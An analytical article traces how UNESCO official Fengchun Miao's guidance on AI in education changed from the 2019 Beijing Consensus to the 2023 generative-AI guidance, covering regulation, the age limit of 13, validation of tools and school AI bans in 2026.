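# How Fengchun Miao's positions on AI in education changed after ChatGPT

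## Who is Fengchun Miao, and whose views do the UNESCO texts state?

Fengchun Miao heads the Unit for Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Education at UNESCO, the Paris-based United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He has led the drafting of UNESCO's main guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) in schools, and his unit advises governments that want their own policies. Readers can follow his position through five UNESCO texts, two published before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and three published afterwards.

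ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, to a mass public. A student can ask it for a finished essay and get one. Before then, the AI sold to schools mostly did other jobs, such as choosing a pupil's next exercise or scoring an essay the pupil had written. Miao's working definition of AI covered both kinds. In *AI and education*, Miao, Holmes and colleagues (2021) described AI as computer systems designed to interact with the world through capabilities that people usually think of as human. They also quoted a UNESCO ethics commission that listed "producing creative work" among the things such machines might imitate, a description that fits ChatGPT.

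Miao and his co-authors tie their advice to SDG 4, the fourth of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that United Nations members set for 2030. Its aim is inclusive, equitable, good-quality education and lifelong learning for everyone. UNESCO coordinates the work towards this goal, which helps explain why its staff keep returning to access, cost and inequality when they write about classroom software.

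The five texts, in order:

- May 2019: UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), the 44-paragraph outcome document of an international conference in Beijing.
- 2021: *AI and education: Guidance for policy-makers*, by Miao and colleagues (from here on, the 2021 guidance). Later UNESCO texts date it 2022.
- September 2023: *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, by Miao and Wayne Holmes (the 2023 guidance). UNESCO published it on 7 September, according to Arab News' *UNESCO seeks regulation in first guidance on GenAI use in education* (2023).
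- 2024: Miao and Shiohira's *AI competency framework for students* (2024).
- 2024: *AI competency framework for teachers*, by Miao and Mutlu Cukurova.

### Post and career

Before joining UNESCO, Miao was Director-General of the National Research Centre for Computer Education, part of China's Ministry of Education, according to the Council of Europe's short biography, *Fengchun Miao*. There he was responsible for policy on information and communication technology (ICT) in education and for students' ICT curriculum standards, and he managed a national association for the use of ICT in schools. He is also a professor on leave from Beijing Normal University, according to a symposium programme from SEAMEO (2023), the organisation of Southeast Asian education ministers.

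His unit was still called the Unit for ICT in Education when the Beijing conference met in 2019, and had its present name by 2021. Its work is broader than AI. Miao manages a UNESCO prize for the use of ICT in education, has run the agency's annual Mobile Learning Week (Digital Learning Week since 2023), and advises on open educational resources, which are teaching materials anyone may reuse. WISE's *Fengchun Miao*, a profile on the site of a Qatari education summit, adds that he represents education on UNESCO's internal AI taskforce and on the UN's inter-agency working group on AI. Miao's *Human-centred AI competency development* (2026), the slides for a talk he gave in Hong Kong, lists seminars for the Arab States, Africa, Latin America and Asia between April 2024 and December 2025. The programme entry for that talk, the University of Hong Kong's *AI Competencies for Schools and Higher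 Education Institutions* (2026), still gives his title as chief on 15 May 2026.

Most of this comes from speaker biographies, which are soft evidence. They agree on Miao's post and professorship but not on the number of publications. In February 2023, SEAMEO credited Miao with more than 20 important UNESCO publications as leading author. WISE put the figure at more than 10, in a profile that must be later because it includes the 2023 guidance. The University of Jordan's *Keynote Speakers* gives a figure of more than 30 major reports. The three were presumably counting different things, but the disagreement is a reason to check the texts themselves for who wrote what.

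Miao's unit belongs to the Future of Learning and Innovation Division, which Sobhi Tawil directed when the 2021 guidance and the student framework appeared. The division is part of the Education Sector, which Stefania Giannini then led as Assistant Director-General, and she signed the forewords to both texts. Tawil and Miao also wrote a journal article, *Steering the Digital Transformation of Education* (2024), and in its subtitle they called the human-centred approach they set out "UNESCO's".

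### Who answers for each text

The Beijing Consensus is the hardest of the five texts to attribute to Miao. It is written in the name of "the participants": 50 ministers and vice ministers, and around 500 representatives of more than 100 member states, UN agencies, universities, civil society and companies. They recommended that governments "consider implementing" a list of actions, each in line with its own laws, and invited UNESCO's Director-General to take on others. They made no binding commitments. The text does not list its drafters, and Miao's name appears only once, in the e-mail address for further information.

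The biographies give him a much larger part. SEAMEO and WISE both credit him with leading "the development and adoption of the Beijing Consensus", while the University of Jordan says only that he "oversaw the release". The SEAMEO and WISE biographies share whole sentences, so they probably come from one original, quite possibly Miao's own, and count as a single source. Still, Miao headed the responsible unit and had organised the conference, so it would be odd if he had taken no part in preparing its outcome document. But even a lead drafter, writing for several hundred people and 50 ministerial delegations, writes what they will accept. A paragraph of the Consensus is therefore evidence of what Miao was willing to help get adopted, but poor evidence of what he would have written alone.

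One consequence is slightly comic. The participants invited UNESCO to develop guidelines for education policy-makers and to help build AI skills into the competency frameworks for teachers. Miao's unit then did the first in 2021 and took up the second in 2024, and Giannini introduced the 2021 guidance as part of carrying out the Consensus. If the biographies are right, Miao helped to draft the request that he went on to answer. (This is ordinary practice in international organisations, where the secretariat usually prepares the papers.)

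Later descriptions have also overstated the status of the Consensus. Miao and Shiohira wrote in 2024 that "governments" had adopted it, which leaves out the academics, campaigners and company representatives who took part, and makes a conference text sound like an agreement between states. UNESCO's member states adopted an instrument on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, at their General Conference in November 2021, but none of the five texts has that standing. UNESCO's list of its publications doesn't make this clear, because it puts the Consensus and the two guidance documents under one heading that runs from "instrument" to "conference reports".

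The views in the 2021 guidance can be attributed to four named authors. According to its acknowledgements, Miao and Holmes conceived the framework and were the principal authors. Holmes had been principal researcher in education at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The other two authors, Ronghuai Huang and Hui Zhang, worked at Beijing Normal University. Seven UNESCO specialists, including Tawil, contributed to the guidance or reviewed it, and five outside experts from Southeast Asia, China, South Africa, Chile and the United Kingdom also helped.

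According to the disclaimer on the imprint page, the ideas and opinions are the authors', "not necessarily those of UNESCO", and do not commit the organisation. A few pages later, Giannini recommends the authors' "humanistic policy approach" to governments. UNESCO thus published and promoted the guidance while keeping the right to disown any sentence in it. The disclaimer is stock wording that appears word for word in Miao and Shiohira's framework, so it should not be read as a sign of a quarrel between Miao and his employer. Formally, though, it means that the opinions in these texts belong to the people who signed them.

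The credits of the 2023 guidance are much the same. Miao led the drafting, Holmes (by then at University College London) co-drafted it, and the opinions are again theirs and do not commit UNESCO. Hardly anyone outside UNESCO noticed that distinction. Arab News reported that UNESCO was seeking regulation and urging governments to set an age limit, and a busy official would have read the guidance the same way. Giannini, also at UNESCO, took a position on the new tools in her own paper, *Generative AI and the future of education*, which UNESCO lists separately as a "think-piece".

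Miao again led the drafting of the 2024 student framework, this time with Kelly Shiohira, director of the Global Science of Learning Education Network. More people took part than in 2021. Two outside specialists contributed, an international working group advised, and UNESCO held three international consultation meetings and several rounds of online consultation. The peer reviewers included staff of Quebec's education council and of the province's commission on ethics in science and technology. Miao and Cukurova, of University College London, wrote the companion framework for teachers.

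Miao's talks don't clearly separate his own views from UNESCO's either. East China Normal University posted one of his keynotes, *ICI International Conference║Report Shared by UNESCO Feng Chunmiao* (2022), on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. In a note at the top, the university warns that the content is only the speaker's personal opinion. But Miao speaks as an official. He begins by offering to share UNESCO's "vision and experience", and tells the audience what AI will and won't do for education "according to UNESCO".

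The 2021 and 2023 texts are the best pair for finding a change in Miao's views, because they share the same two principal authors, publisher and disclaimer, although the subject narrowed from AI in general to generative AI. The 2019 text was a conference declaration and the 2021 text was a book with named authors, so a new emphasis in 2021 may only mean that fewer people had to agree. A shift in 2024 could be partly due to Shiohira, Cukurova or the consultations.

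### China, the funders and UNESCO itself

A critic looking for outside influence on the texts would start with China. The Chinese government co-organised the 2019 conference with UNESCO, and the city of Beijing hosted it. The Weidong Group of China paid for the 2021 guidance. Two of its four authors worked at Beijing Normal University, and a third, Miao, is on leave from a chair there. TAL Education Group, a Chinese tutoring company, gave a grant for the student framework, and UNESCO thanked it both for the grant and for promoting AI's potential in education. In April 2026, Giannini's former post went to a Chinese physicist and university leader, according to ICCSD's *UNESCO Appoints Chinese Professor Chen Qun as Assistant Director-general for Education* (2026), but this has no bearing on the five texts, which were already out.

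These ties show that Chinese institutions had access and that the companies among them stood to gain from schools that welcome AI. They don't show whether those institutions changed the wording of the texts, but the Beijing Consensus contains at least one likely trace of their influence. In its second paragraph, the participants hope to contribute to "the shared future for mankind", a set phrase of Chinese diplomacy under Xi Jinping. The phrase is confined to half a sentence of the preamble, however. A few paragraphs later, the participants affirm that the development of AI should be "human-controlled and centred on people", and they ground UNESCO's humanistic approach in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

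The influence of TAL's money is harder to trace. Miao and Shiohira complain that private companies too often shape what counts as AI competence, and that company training teaches students to operate "profit-driven AI platforms". That counts against the suspicion that TAL paid for an advertisement, but the funding could have had a subtler influence. A company that sells educational technology can benefit without being praised if the authors take for granted that AI is coming into every classroom and discuss only how to prepare. Acknowledgements can't show whether a funder encouraged that assumption or the authors held it anyway, as plenty of people with no Chinese funding do, but drafts and correspondence might.

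A 2026 study in the *Journal of Education Policy* addressed the broader question of what UNESCO is doing in this field. A notice about the study, published under the same title, *Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance* (Scapin, 2026), describes its subject as the tensions between human rights principles, member states' priorities, rapid digital change and the influence of big technology companies. On that account, UNESCO faces pressure from several sides, and looking only for China's influence would miss some of it.

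Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, described the argument in more detail. UNESCO sees itself as both a champion of human rights and justice and a body that anticipates disruptive technologies and sometimes helps them along. The study examines how UNESCO observes what countries do, builds their capacity, and sets norms. It draws on four bodies of theory, including Michel Foucault's work on how institutions govern people through knowledge and norms as well as through orders. It finds a "structural decoupling" between UNESCO's "rhetorical commitments" and its policy implementation, meaning that the gap between the agency's principles and its practice results from how the organisation works, and better intentions would not be enough to close it. From this, Downes suspected that UNESCO may see AI in education as a chance to enlarge its own role in governing. He also found the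 paper more of a jigsaw puzzle than a chain of argument, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

The study is about an organisation, so it can't show whether Miao meant what he wrote in 2021 or in 2023, but it does limit what a comparison of the texts can prove. If the finding is right, the stricter wording after ChatGPT changed what UNESCO's authors asked of governments, while the agency's own programmes may have carried on as before. Miao would then be in an awkward position, because he drafts the commitments and also runs much of the training and advice that should put them into practice.

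## What did the 2019 and 2021 texts want governments to do with AI in education?

In 2019 the participants in the Beijing conference wanted governments to bring AI into nearly every part of education, under human control and with laws to protect students' data. In 2021 Miao and his co-authors turned these aims into planning advice. They kept much of the ambition, but they had closely examined the software already on sale to schools and had a low opinion of it.

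### The Beijing Consensus

In paragraph 2 of UNESCO's text, the participants commit themselves to policies aimed at "the systematic integration of AI and education". Under paragraphs 8 and 9, governments should plan across ministries, begin with whatever is holding back SDG 4 locally, and fit AI into their existing education policy. They should also weigh AI against their other priorities in education and look for public, private and international money.

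Paragraph 10 concerns education management information systems, the databases ministries use to track pupils, staff and schools. The participants hoped AI would improve the data and so make schooling fairer and more personalised. In paragraph 16 they recommend tools for adaptive learning (software that adjusts to each student), for judging several dimensions of a student's competence, and for large-scale and remote assessment.

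The boldest recommendation, in paragraph 20, is that governments should adopt AI platforms and learning analytics, the statistical analysis of data about learners, as "key technologies" for lifelong learning. People could then have personalised learning "anytime, anywhere and potentially for anyone", and carry certified results from one place of study to another. The same sentence ends "with respect for learners' agency", but the Consensus doesn't explain learners' agency or mention it anywhere else.

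The safeguards are just as broad. Besides human control, the participants called in paragraph 7 for AI that enhances human capacities and is ethical, non-discriminatory, transparent and open to audit. In paragraph 12, they said that contact between teachers and learners must stay at the core of education, that teachers "cannot be displaced by machines", and that governments should protect teachers' rights and working conditions. Paragraph 14 limits AI tools to cases where the benefits "clearly outweigh the risks", and to well-defined learning tasks. This test could be demanding, but the participants didn't say who should apply it or how.

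In paragraphs 28 to 30, the participants note that bias can enter through the training data or the way people build and use an algorithm. They recommend comprehensive data protection laws, and new or adjusted regulation for the responsible development and use of AI in learning. So Miao's unit was already associated with a call to regulate AI in education more than three years before ChatGPT, though the call didn't include a minimum age or mention children's consent.

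In paragraph 31, the participants concede a "lack of systematic studies" on what AI does in education, even though they recommend adopting it in paragraphs 16 and 20. In response, they ask governments to support research on how AI affects learning, including comparisons between countries, to run school-wide pilots and scale up what works (paragraph 15), and to consider ways of measuring the effects (paragraph 32). They don't ask governments to wait for the results before adopting platforms.

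UNESCO (2019), the official conference report, gives some idea of where the optimism came from. Miao had devised the meeting's structure and topics. The keynote session on the future of education had five speakers: a Chinese vice minister, the heads of three Chinese companies, and a British academic. The chief executive of one of the companies, iFLYTEK, presented the company's own evaluation, which reported that its platform cut teachers' time by 53% and raised efficiency by 26%. Other speakers were more wary. Dennis Sinyolo of Zimbabwe objected to AI that evaluates what is testable and ignores qualities such as tolerance and adaptability. He also wanted a UN convention on the ethical use of AI in education, which the Consensus did not include. The report calls for a regulatory framework "agile enough so as not to discourage innovation", which suggests a light touch.

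### From declaration to plan

Miao and colleagues reprinted 30 of the 44 paragraphs of the Consensus in boxes beside their own chapters, and drew on it for their recommendations. They gave governments four strategic targets:

- inclusive and equitable use of AI in education;
- use of AI to improve education and learning;
- skills for living with AI, including how it works and what it means for humanity;
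- transparent and auditable use of education data.

Poorer countries, they added, might have to start with gaps in infrastructure and funding.

The 2021 text says that before setting goals, a ministry should ask whether AI suits its problem at all, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. It recommends a cost-value assessment to answer this. The ministry would weigh educational benefits, such as greater effectiveness, efficiency and access, against the costs of equipment, training and integration, and the risks of lower trust and autonomy, poorer content and misuse of data. This makes the "clearly outweigh" test of 2019 somewhat more specific. But the assessment is still a checklist rather than a method, because the text doesn't explain how to weigh, say, a loss of student autonomy against a gain in access.

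The ministry should then check whether the country has the internet connections, data, AI tools and local specialists it needs, and whether the officials who would run the policy have the right skills. Miao and colleagues also wanted governments to base their plans on local needs "rather than the market", and to analyse benefits and risks before adopting anything at scale. A central board would oversee the policy, with one body to coordinate partners and another team to carry out the policy.

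The master plan itself covers management, learning and assessment, teachers, lifelong learning, and skills for life and work. Much of it is encouragement to explore what AI can do, including system-wide predictions of the skills an economy will need. But some of the instructions are restrictive:

- Prevent institutions from using AI for surveillance.
- Tell students what data the school collects about them and how it may affect their studies, careers and social lives.
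- Protect play, leisure, social contact and school breaks.
- Don't let AI be the only means of predicting a student's future education or career.
- Train teachers before a platform arrives, and make sure that they can still do their jobs when it fails.

The authors were less firm about examinations. They advised caution with automatic marking, even for questions with set answers, but told governments to "test and evaluate" facial recognition for supervising remote exams, from "a humanistic perspective". Doing so would probably require a school to use some of the surveillance they had just told it to prevent.

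The 2021 guidance has a section on pilots and evidence. It says governments should choose what to test according to educational priorities "rather than novelty or hype", and run large pilots of outside suppliers' systems to see whether they suit local culture, students and teaching aims. Governments should also check vendors' claims "systematically and rigorously" against criteria for the data, algorithms and teaching practices involved, an early form of the validation that Miao and Holmes asked for in 2023. The guidance also recommends calculating the environmental cost and funding research outside government and company programmes, so that vested interests have less influence over what gets built and how it is judged.

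In the final set of recommendations, on local innovation, the authors advise governments to attract corporate investment "to create an evidence base". They also ask for independent evaluations of consumer products, but they don't explain how a ministry could take a company's money for evidence without letting the company influence it. They list Squirrel AI as an example under pilot testing, though it is one of the commercial tutoring systems they had criticised as a class 20 pages earlier. They list AlphaEgg, a child-care robot made by iFLYTEK, under students' agency and well-being. An official who read the examples without the analysis could mistake them for recommendations to buy these products.

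### What the authors hoped for

Miao and colleagues complained that AI in education mostly automated outdated classroom practice, and they suggested a few better uses to start a discussion. One was a lifelong learning companion, a smartphone tool that people could use from school into old age. It would start from learners' interests and goals rather than a fixed course, help them decide what, where and how to learn, and prompt them to revise their long-term aims. Miao and colleagues thought this "would not necessarily be difficult" technically, but they knew of no commercial product and little research.

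They also hoped that software could assess students continuously. They saw little evidence that high-stakes exams are valid, reliable or accurate, and argued that such exams push schools into teaching to the test. Software could instead follow a student's progress, give feedback and judge mastery along the way. The results could go into an electronic portfolio, together with achievements from outside school such as learning an instrument, and the student would decide which parts to show a university or an employer. They acknowledged that continuous assessment involves continuous surveillance of students, and left open how to avoid it.

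### The case against the products on sale

The longest criticism in the 2021 guidance concerns intelligent tutoring systems. These systems lead a student step by step through a structured subject such as mathematics, estimate what the student has understood, and adjust the difficulty and hints. By 2021, researchers had studied them for more than 40 years, companies were selling over 60 of them, and millions of students had used one.

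Developers advertised these systems as personalised learning. Miao and colleagues replied that they usually personalise "only the pathways to prescribed content". Two students may get different exercises in a different order, but both are heading for a destination that somebody else chose. Personalising the outcomes would mean letting students pursue ambitions of their own, and that is what the authors meant by promoting student agency. They later complained that people who praise personalisation rarely make clear which kind they want. (The same complaint applies to paragraph 20 of the Consensus.)

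One could answer that a fixed destination is fine for a subject like fractions, which children need to learn whatever their ambitions, and that a better route is worth having. The authors don't address this reply directly, but they have a second objection that it doesn't answer: tutoring systems mostly transmit knowledge, and so neglect other methods that learning researchers value, such as group work, guided discovery, and letting students struggle productively with a problem.

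The 2021 text also expressed doubt that the products worked. Some tutoring systems built by researchers had compared well with whole-class teaching, but there was "limited robust evidence" that commercial ones were as effective as the sellers claimed. The apparent benefits of many AI tools might come from novelty. When schools closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, companies reported large increases in registered users, but the text found little evidence that the software had done much more than "virtual child-minding". It put more emphasis on the lack of evidence than the rapporteurs in Beijing, who had written that evidence of better learning outcomes was somewhat scarce but did exist.

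When all the students in a class are using a tutoring system, the teacher often sits at a desk watching a dashboard and can't see the data after walking away. Researchers had responded with Lumilo, augmented-reality glasses that display a label above each student's head showing misconceptions or inattention. Miao and colleagues found Lumilo clever, but noted that it solves a problem "only triggered by another use of AI technology" and raises questions about the right to privacy.

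Privacy was a larger concern where schools had installed cameras above the blackboard to check whether students were paying attention. One system sorted faces into seven emotions and alerted the teacher when it classed a student as distracted. Students became anxious and changed their behaviour. Other developers sold headbands that measure electrical activity in the brain, and made claims about learning that neuroscientists questioned. In October 2019, five months after the Beijing conference, Chinese authorities began requiring parental consent and data encryption. According to the 2021 text, this halted the use of both technologies in Chinese schools, "although possibly only temporarily".

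Consent is a problem even with milder tools, because children, and some students with learning difficulties, may be unable to give it in any informed sense. The authors told governments to address this, but suggested neither an age at which a child could decide nor a person who should decide instead. They also wanted laws that would let teachers, students and parents trace and audit the collection and analysis of educational data. Outside Europe, they noted, fewer than 30% of countries had comprehensive data protection laws. (In the report of the Beijing conference, UNESCO had Giannini giving "fewer than 30%" as the figure for European countries, which is hard to believe a year after the EU's data protection regulation took effect.)

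Section 4.5 of the 2021 guidance argues that adaptive software could harm learner agency even if teachers keep their jobs. Students would spend less time with one another, machines would make more of the decisions, and lessons would focus more on the knowledge that is easiest to automate. Young people could then miss chances to develop independent thought, self-regulation and critical thinking. The section gives little evidence for this. Its three paragraphs include only one real case, Summit Learning, a system used in around 400 schools. Students at more than one of these schools walked out in protest at the hours they spent in front of a screen, but the programme's funder, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, disputed their claims. The section acknowledges that the long-term effects are unknown.

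In their introduction, they wrote that the "main worries" might be about AI overpowering human agency, but the "more imminent concerns" were the misuse of personal data and the chance that AI would make inequality worse. So they thought these other harms would arrive first, not that agency mattered less. That was reasonable when schools were already buying cameras and few countries had a data law.

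### Machine-written text before ChatGPT

Miao and colleagues foresaw AI-written assignments, which soon became a major concern for teachers. In a passage on automatic essay marking, they predict that "deep-fake" assignments, which AI writes in imitation of a particular student's style, will be "very difficult to detect". An endnote cites an early sample on OpenAI's website. Elsewhere they say that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, can produce "impressive human-like text" but doesn't understand it.

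None of their recommendations follows this up. They advise on marking software and on pilots of chatbots and of art and music generators, but not on what a school should do when students hand in machine-written essays. They may have expected more time before this became a problem. Their chapter on the technology repeats suggestions that progress in AI would soon level off, and says AI is worse than a two-year-old child at holding an in-depth conversation, though an endnote adds that banks' chatbots might be starting to change this. These opinions were common in 2021 but out of date by the end of 2022.

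The 2022 keynote for East China Normal University was closer to Miao's later positions. He said the world was entering an era in which "machine algorithms are generating knowledge on their own", which he called "dehumanized knowledge production". He argued that a theory of learning that ignored this would fall short. The posted English is rough, so individual words shouldn't be read too closely, but the argument is clear enough. Miao wanted a "digital humanism" that valued people for more than their economic use, and he contrasted this with the emphasis on human resources at organisations such as the OECD. He also said that his unit was planning guidelines on the ethics of AI in education and was already developing two AI literacy frameworks, one for students and one for teachers. The 2024 competency frameworks therefore seem to have been under way before ChatGPT was released.

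## What rules did the 2023 guidance ask for after ChatGPT?

Miao and Holmes wanted governments to regulate generative AI before education came to rely on it. They also proposed a minimum age of 13 for talking to chatbots unsupervised, and wanted schools to check AI tools before and after adopting them.

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. UNESCO held a roundtable on the subject for education ministers in May. In June, UNESCO warned that generative AI was entering schools too quickly and with too little public scrutiny, according to StateScoop, an American news site on government technology. By July, Miao and Holmes knew of only one country, China, with official rules specifically for generative AI.

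China's rules require companies to label some AI-generated content and to keep minors from becoming dependent on their services. They also require the output to reflect "core socialist values". The number of countries with rules is therefore a poor measure of how well governments protect pupils.

### Regulation first

Miao and Holmes wrote that generative AI "first needs to be regulated" before education could benefit from it. They didn't ask for a moratorium, which would have kept the tools out of schools for the years it takes to write data protection and copyright laws, and later in the same document they suggest ways to use the tools in teaching and research. The claim makes more sense as a point about responsibility, since a government can decide what a company may do with children's data and a teacher choosing an app can't.

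Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, made a similar point in the release announcing the guidance. She said generative AI "cannot be integrated into education without public engagement" and government safeguards. GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education, reproduced the release.

Miao and Holmes announce six steps for governments and then list seven:

1. Join an international or regional data protection regime, or pass a national law.
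2. Adopt or revise a national AI strategy that covers the whole of government, and fund it.
3. Put specific rules on the ethics of AI into force.
4. Adjust or enforce copyright law to deal with AI-generated content.
5. Write a regulatory framework for generative AI itself.
6. Help schools, universities and researchers learn to use the tools properly.
7. Consider what generative AI will mean for education and research in the long term.

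An education minister could lead on the last two. The others are mostly the responsibility of parliaments and the ministries for justice, trade or digital affairs, so an education minister who followed the list in order would have to wait a long time for them to act.

Miao and Holmes then divide the duties among four groups. Governments should coordinate their ministries, classify AI systems by risk, protect personal data and enforce an age limit, without stifling innovation. Providers, who have the longest list, should take responsibility for what their systems do, use trustworthy data, prevent discriminatory output, explain their models, label AI-generated content, state which users and purposes a tool is suitable for, and handle complaints.

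The labelling duty addresses a problem that Miao and colleagues had already described in 2021. Jill Watson, an AI assistant, answered students' questions on a forum at Georgia Tech, an American university. It delayed its replies and used humour, and students took it for a person.

The guidance asks schools and universities to validate and audit the tools, watch for long-term effects on pupils' thinking, and consider setting their own age limits. It asks individual users to understand the terms of use, behave ethically and report illegal applications. Relying on users is likely to be the weakest part of the scheme, because they include schoolchildren and few adults read terms of use.

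### The age limit

Miao and Holmes supported an age limit because companies had designed most generative AI tools for adults, the tools could show children unsuitable content or manipulate them, and companies kept releasing new versions before anyone understood the old ones.

Miao and Holmes recommended an age limit more firmly in the body of the guidance than in its summary. In the summary, governments should be "considering" a limit, while in the body, age restrictions on general-purpose AI are "strongly recommended". They also asked each country to hold a public debate on the right age for "independent conversations" with a chatbot, a passage that Euronews (2023) quoted, and set 13 as the minimum. A country that chose 16 would therefore also be following the advice.

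The publicity left out much of this. UNESCO used the heading "An age limit of 13" in its own launch release. The Washington Examiner's *UNESCO recommends age limit of 13 for classroom artificial intelligence use* described a limit on using AI in school, omitting the word "independent". A teacher who asks a chatbot questions in front of ten-year-olds is using AI in school, but the children aren't talking to it on their own. Miao and Holmes contributed to the confusion by not defining an independent conversation.

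Miao and Holmes took the age limit of 13 from American practice. OpenAI's terms required ChatGPT users to be at least 13, and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. Miao and Holmes traced this to the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which they said stops companies from serving children under 13 without parental permission. The act actually restricts the collection of children's personal information, but the effect is much the same for a chatbot that requires an account. The Washington Examiner left out the exception for parental permission and reported that the law bars companies from providing services to children.

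Their account of European law is less accurate. They say that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), users must be at least 16 to use social media without a parent's permission. The relevant article, *Conditions applicable to child's consent in relation to information society services*, covers when a company may process a child's data based on the child's own consent. The default age is 16, but member states may set it as low as 13. The United Kingdom chose 13 while it was still a member. *Child's consent in relation to information society services* (2018), a section of its Data Protection Act, replaced "16 years" with "13 years" and exempted preventive and counselling services. France chose 15, and Germany kept 16.

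The article applies only where consent is the legal ground for using the data. A state school can often rely on its public duties instead, in which case the age of consent may not matter for a tool the school provides.

With this corrected, European law gives less support to a limit of 16 than Miao and Holmes suggest. Their minimum of 13 is the lowest age at which a child doesn't need a parent's consent under either the American or the European rule. A bigger weakness is that both laws deal with personal data, while Miao and Holmes were mostly worried about unsuitable content and manipulation. A persuasive chatbot may easily mislead even a 13-year-old who understands what it means to hand over an e-mail address. Research on how children of different ages respond to chatbots would be a better basis for an age limit.

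Miao and Holmes themselves reported that many commentators found the threshold of 13 too low and favoured 16, and Euronews described that debate as worldwide. The guidance allows a higher age but doesn't give governments a way to choose between 13 and 16.

The other criticism is that children lie about their age. For *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011), danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed American parents and found that many knew their under-age children had Facebook accounts, and had often helped to open them. Miao and Holmes anticipated this problem and asked countries to decide whether a self-declared age was good enough, and to make providers responsible for checking it. But reliable checks usually require an identity document, a face scan or a parent's account, so a rule meant to protect children can lead companies to collect more data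 about them.

### Checking the tools

For Miao and Holmes, validation starts before a school officially adopts a tool. The tool must be tested for bias and other ethical risks, and shown to do no predictable harm, teach effectively, and suit the pupils' ages and abilities. Once the tool is in use, the school should audit it regularly and act quickly if it produces false news, hate speech or deepfakes.

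Giannini, in her 2023 paper on generative AI, pointed out that a new textbook usually needs far more time and authorisation to enter a classroom than an AI tool does. The comparison is good up to a point, but an approved textbook is fixed and the same for every pupil, whereas a chatbot gives a different answer each time and the company can replace the model behind it overnight.

In a sentence that StateScoop quoted, Miao and Holmes call educational institutions "largely unprepared to validate the tools". They still give these institutions much of that work and rely on their sixth step, training, to prepare them for it. There was reason to doubt that training would be enough. UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report* (2023) cited a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 American states, of whom only 11% had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product.

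Ben Williamson, Alex Molnar and Faith Boninger went further in *Time for a Pause* (2024), a policy brief for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado. They urged schools to stop adopting AI until public authorities could oversee it properly, because the systems were opaque and unproven. One could reply that a school can test a model's output without understanding how the model works.

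That reply works for common faults, but rare ones are much harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 exchanges, and a diligent teacher tries 200 exchanges before approving it. The chance that the teacher sees no harmful answer is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. A class of 30 pupils with 20 exchanges each per day would then produce 3,000 exchanges in a school week, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in that week is about 95%. (These numbers are made up, and real failures tend to cluster around certain topics, which helps a tester who knows where to look.)

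The teacher would have to try about 3,000 exchanges to have the same 95% chance of catching the problem in advance, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed. A national body could run these tests on behalf of all schools. Miao and Holmes present national classification of tools as one option and institutional policy as the alternative. For small schools and poor countries, only the national option looks realistic.

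### A language tutor for twelve-year-olds

Suppose a school wants each of its twelve-year-olds to practise Spanish by talking to a chatbot for ten minutes a lesson. The chatbot would correct mistakes and keep the conversation going.

A school following the 2021 advice could have justified this plan fairly easily. Miao and colleagues listed educational chatbots among their "promising examples", and described language tools that compare a learner's pronunciation with recordings of native speakers. The school or ministry would check the seller's claims, test the tool for bias (for instance, whether it recognises speech in a regional accent), arrange consent and run a local pilot. If the pilot went well, lessons could begin. The pupils' age would affect consent and the level of Spanish, but the advice set no minimum age.

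This was less careless than it may sound now, because a school could read most chatbots' answers beforehand. According to the 2021 text, most chatbots at the time picked their answers from scripts written in advance.

Under the 2023 rules, the school would first have to consider the pupils' age. If the pupils talked to a general-purpose chatbot by themselves, at home or in class, the plan would fail because they would be below the minimum age. If the teacher ran one conversation on the classroom screen and pupils suggested replies, the age rule would probably not apply.

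The school's plan falls between these cases. Thirty children talk to thirty chatbots while one adult walks around the room, and it is unclear whether that counts as thirty independent conversations. Miao and Holmes suggest a chatbot coach for language practice, so they can't have meant to rule out such uses entirely. A cautious school would treat the conversations as independent and either wait a year or keep to the shared screen. If it waits, a limit by birthday would split the class for most of the year, because pupils turn 13 on different days. A limit by school year would avoid this.

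If the school found an acceptable arrangement, it would still have to validate the tutor. The provider should state the intended age group, tell pupils they are talking to a machine, and offer a way to complain. The teacher should look for wrong corrections as well as offensive ones, since a beginner can't spot a false rule about the subjunctive. During the year, the school would review a sample of conversations, so it would have to tell pupils and parents that someone will read them.

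### Law and school bans by 2026

The EU had not yet approved its AI Act when the 2023 guidance came out. The act entered into force in August 2024, and parts of it overlap with what Miao and Holmes wanted. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers the attention-tracking cameras that the 2021 guidance criticised. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy.

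The act also classes some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that decide on admissions, evaluate what students have learned or watch for cheating in tests. The Spanish tutor could count as high-risk if it assessed pupils and used the results to steer their learning. Its provider would then have to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight, which would leave the school with less validation to do. The act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The act sets no minimum age for using a chatbot.

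Some American school districts have taken a blunter approach. On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor and schools chancellor announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI through eighth grade, which pupils usually finish at 13 or 14. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). ABC News' *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* (2026) calls the city's system the largest school district in the country.

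Gould (2026) learned the details from four people with knowledge of an internal presentation and reported them in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. High schools may use AI to a limited extent for subjects such as AI literacy and career preparation. Assistive technology remains available to students with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may not use AI for grading. The package also restricts laptops and tablets, and bars most children up to second grade from having individual devices.

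Los Angeles went further and announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week (September 2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

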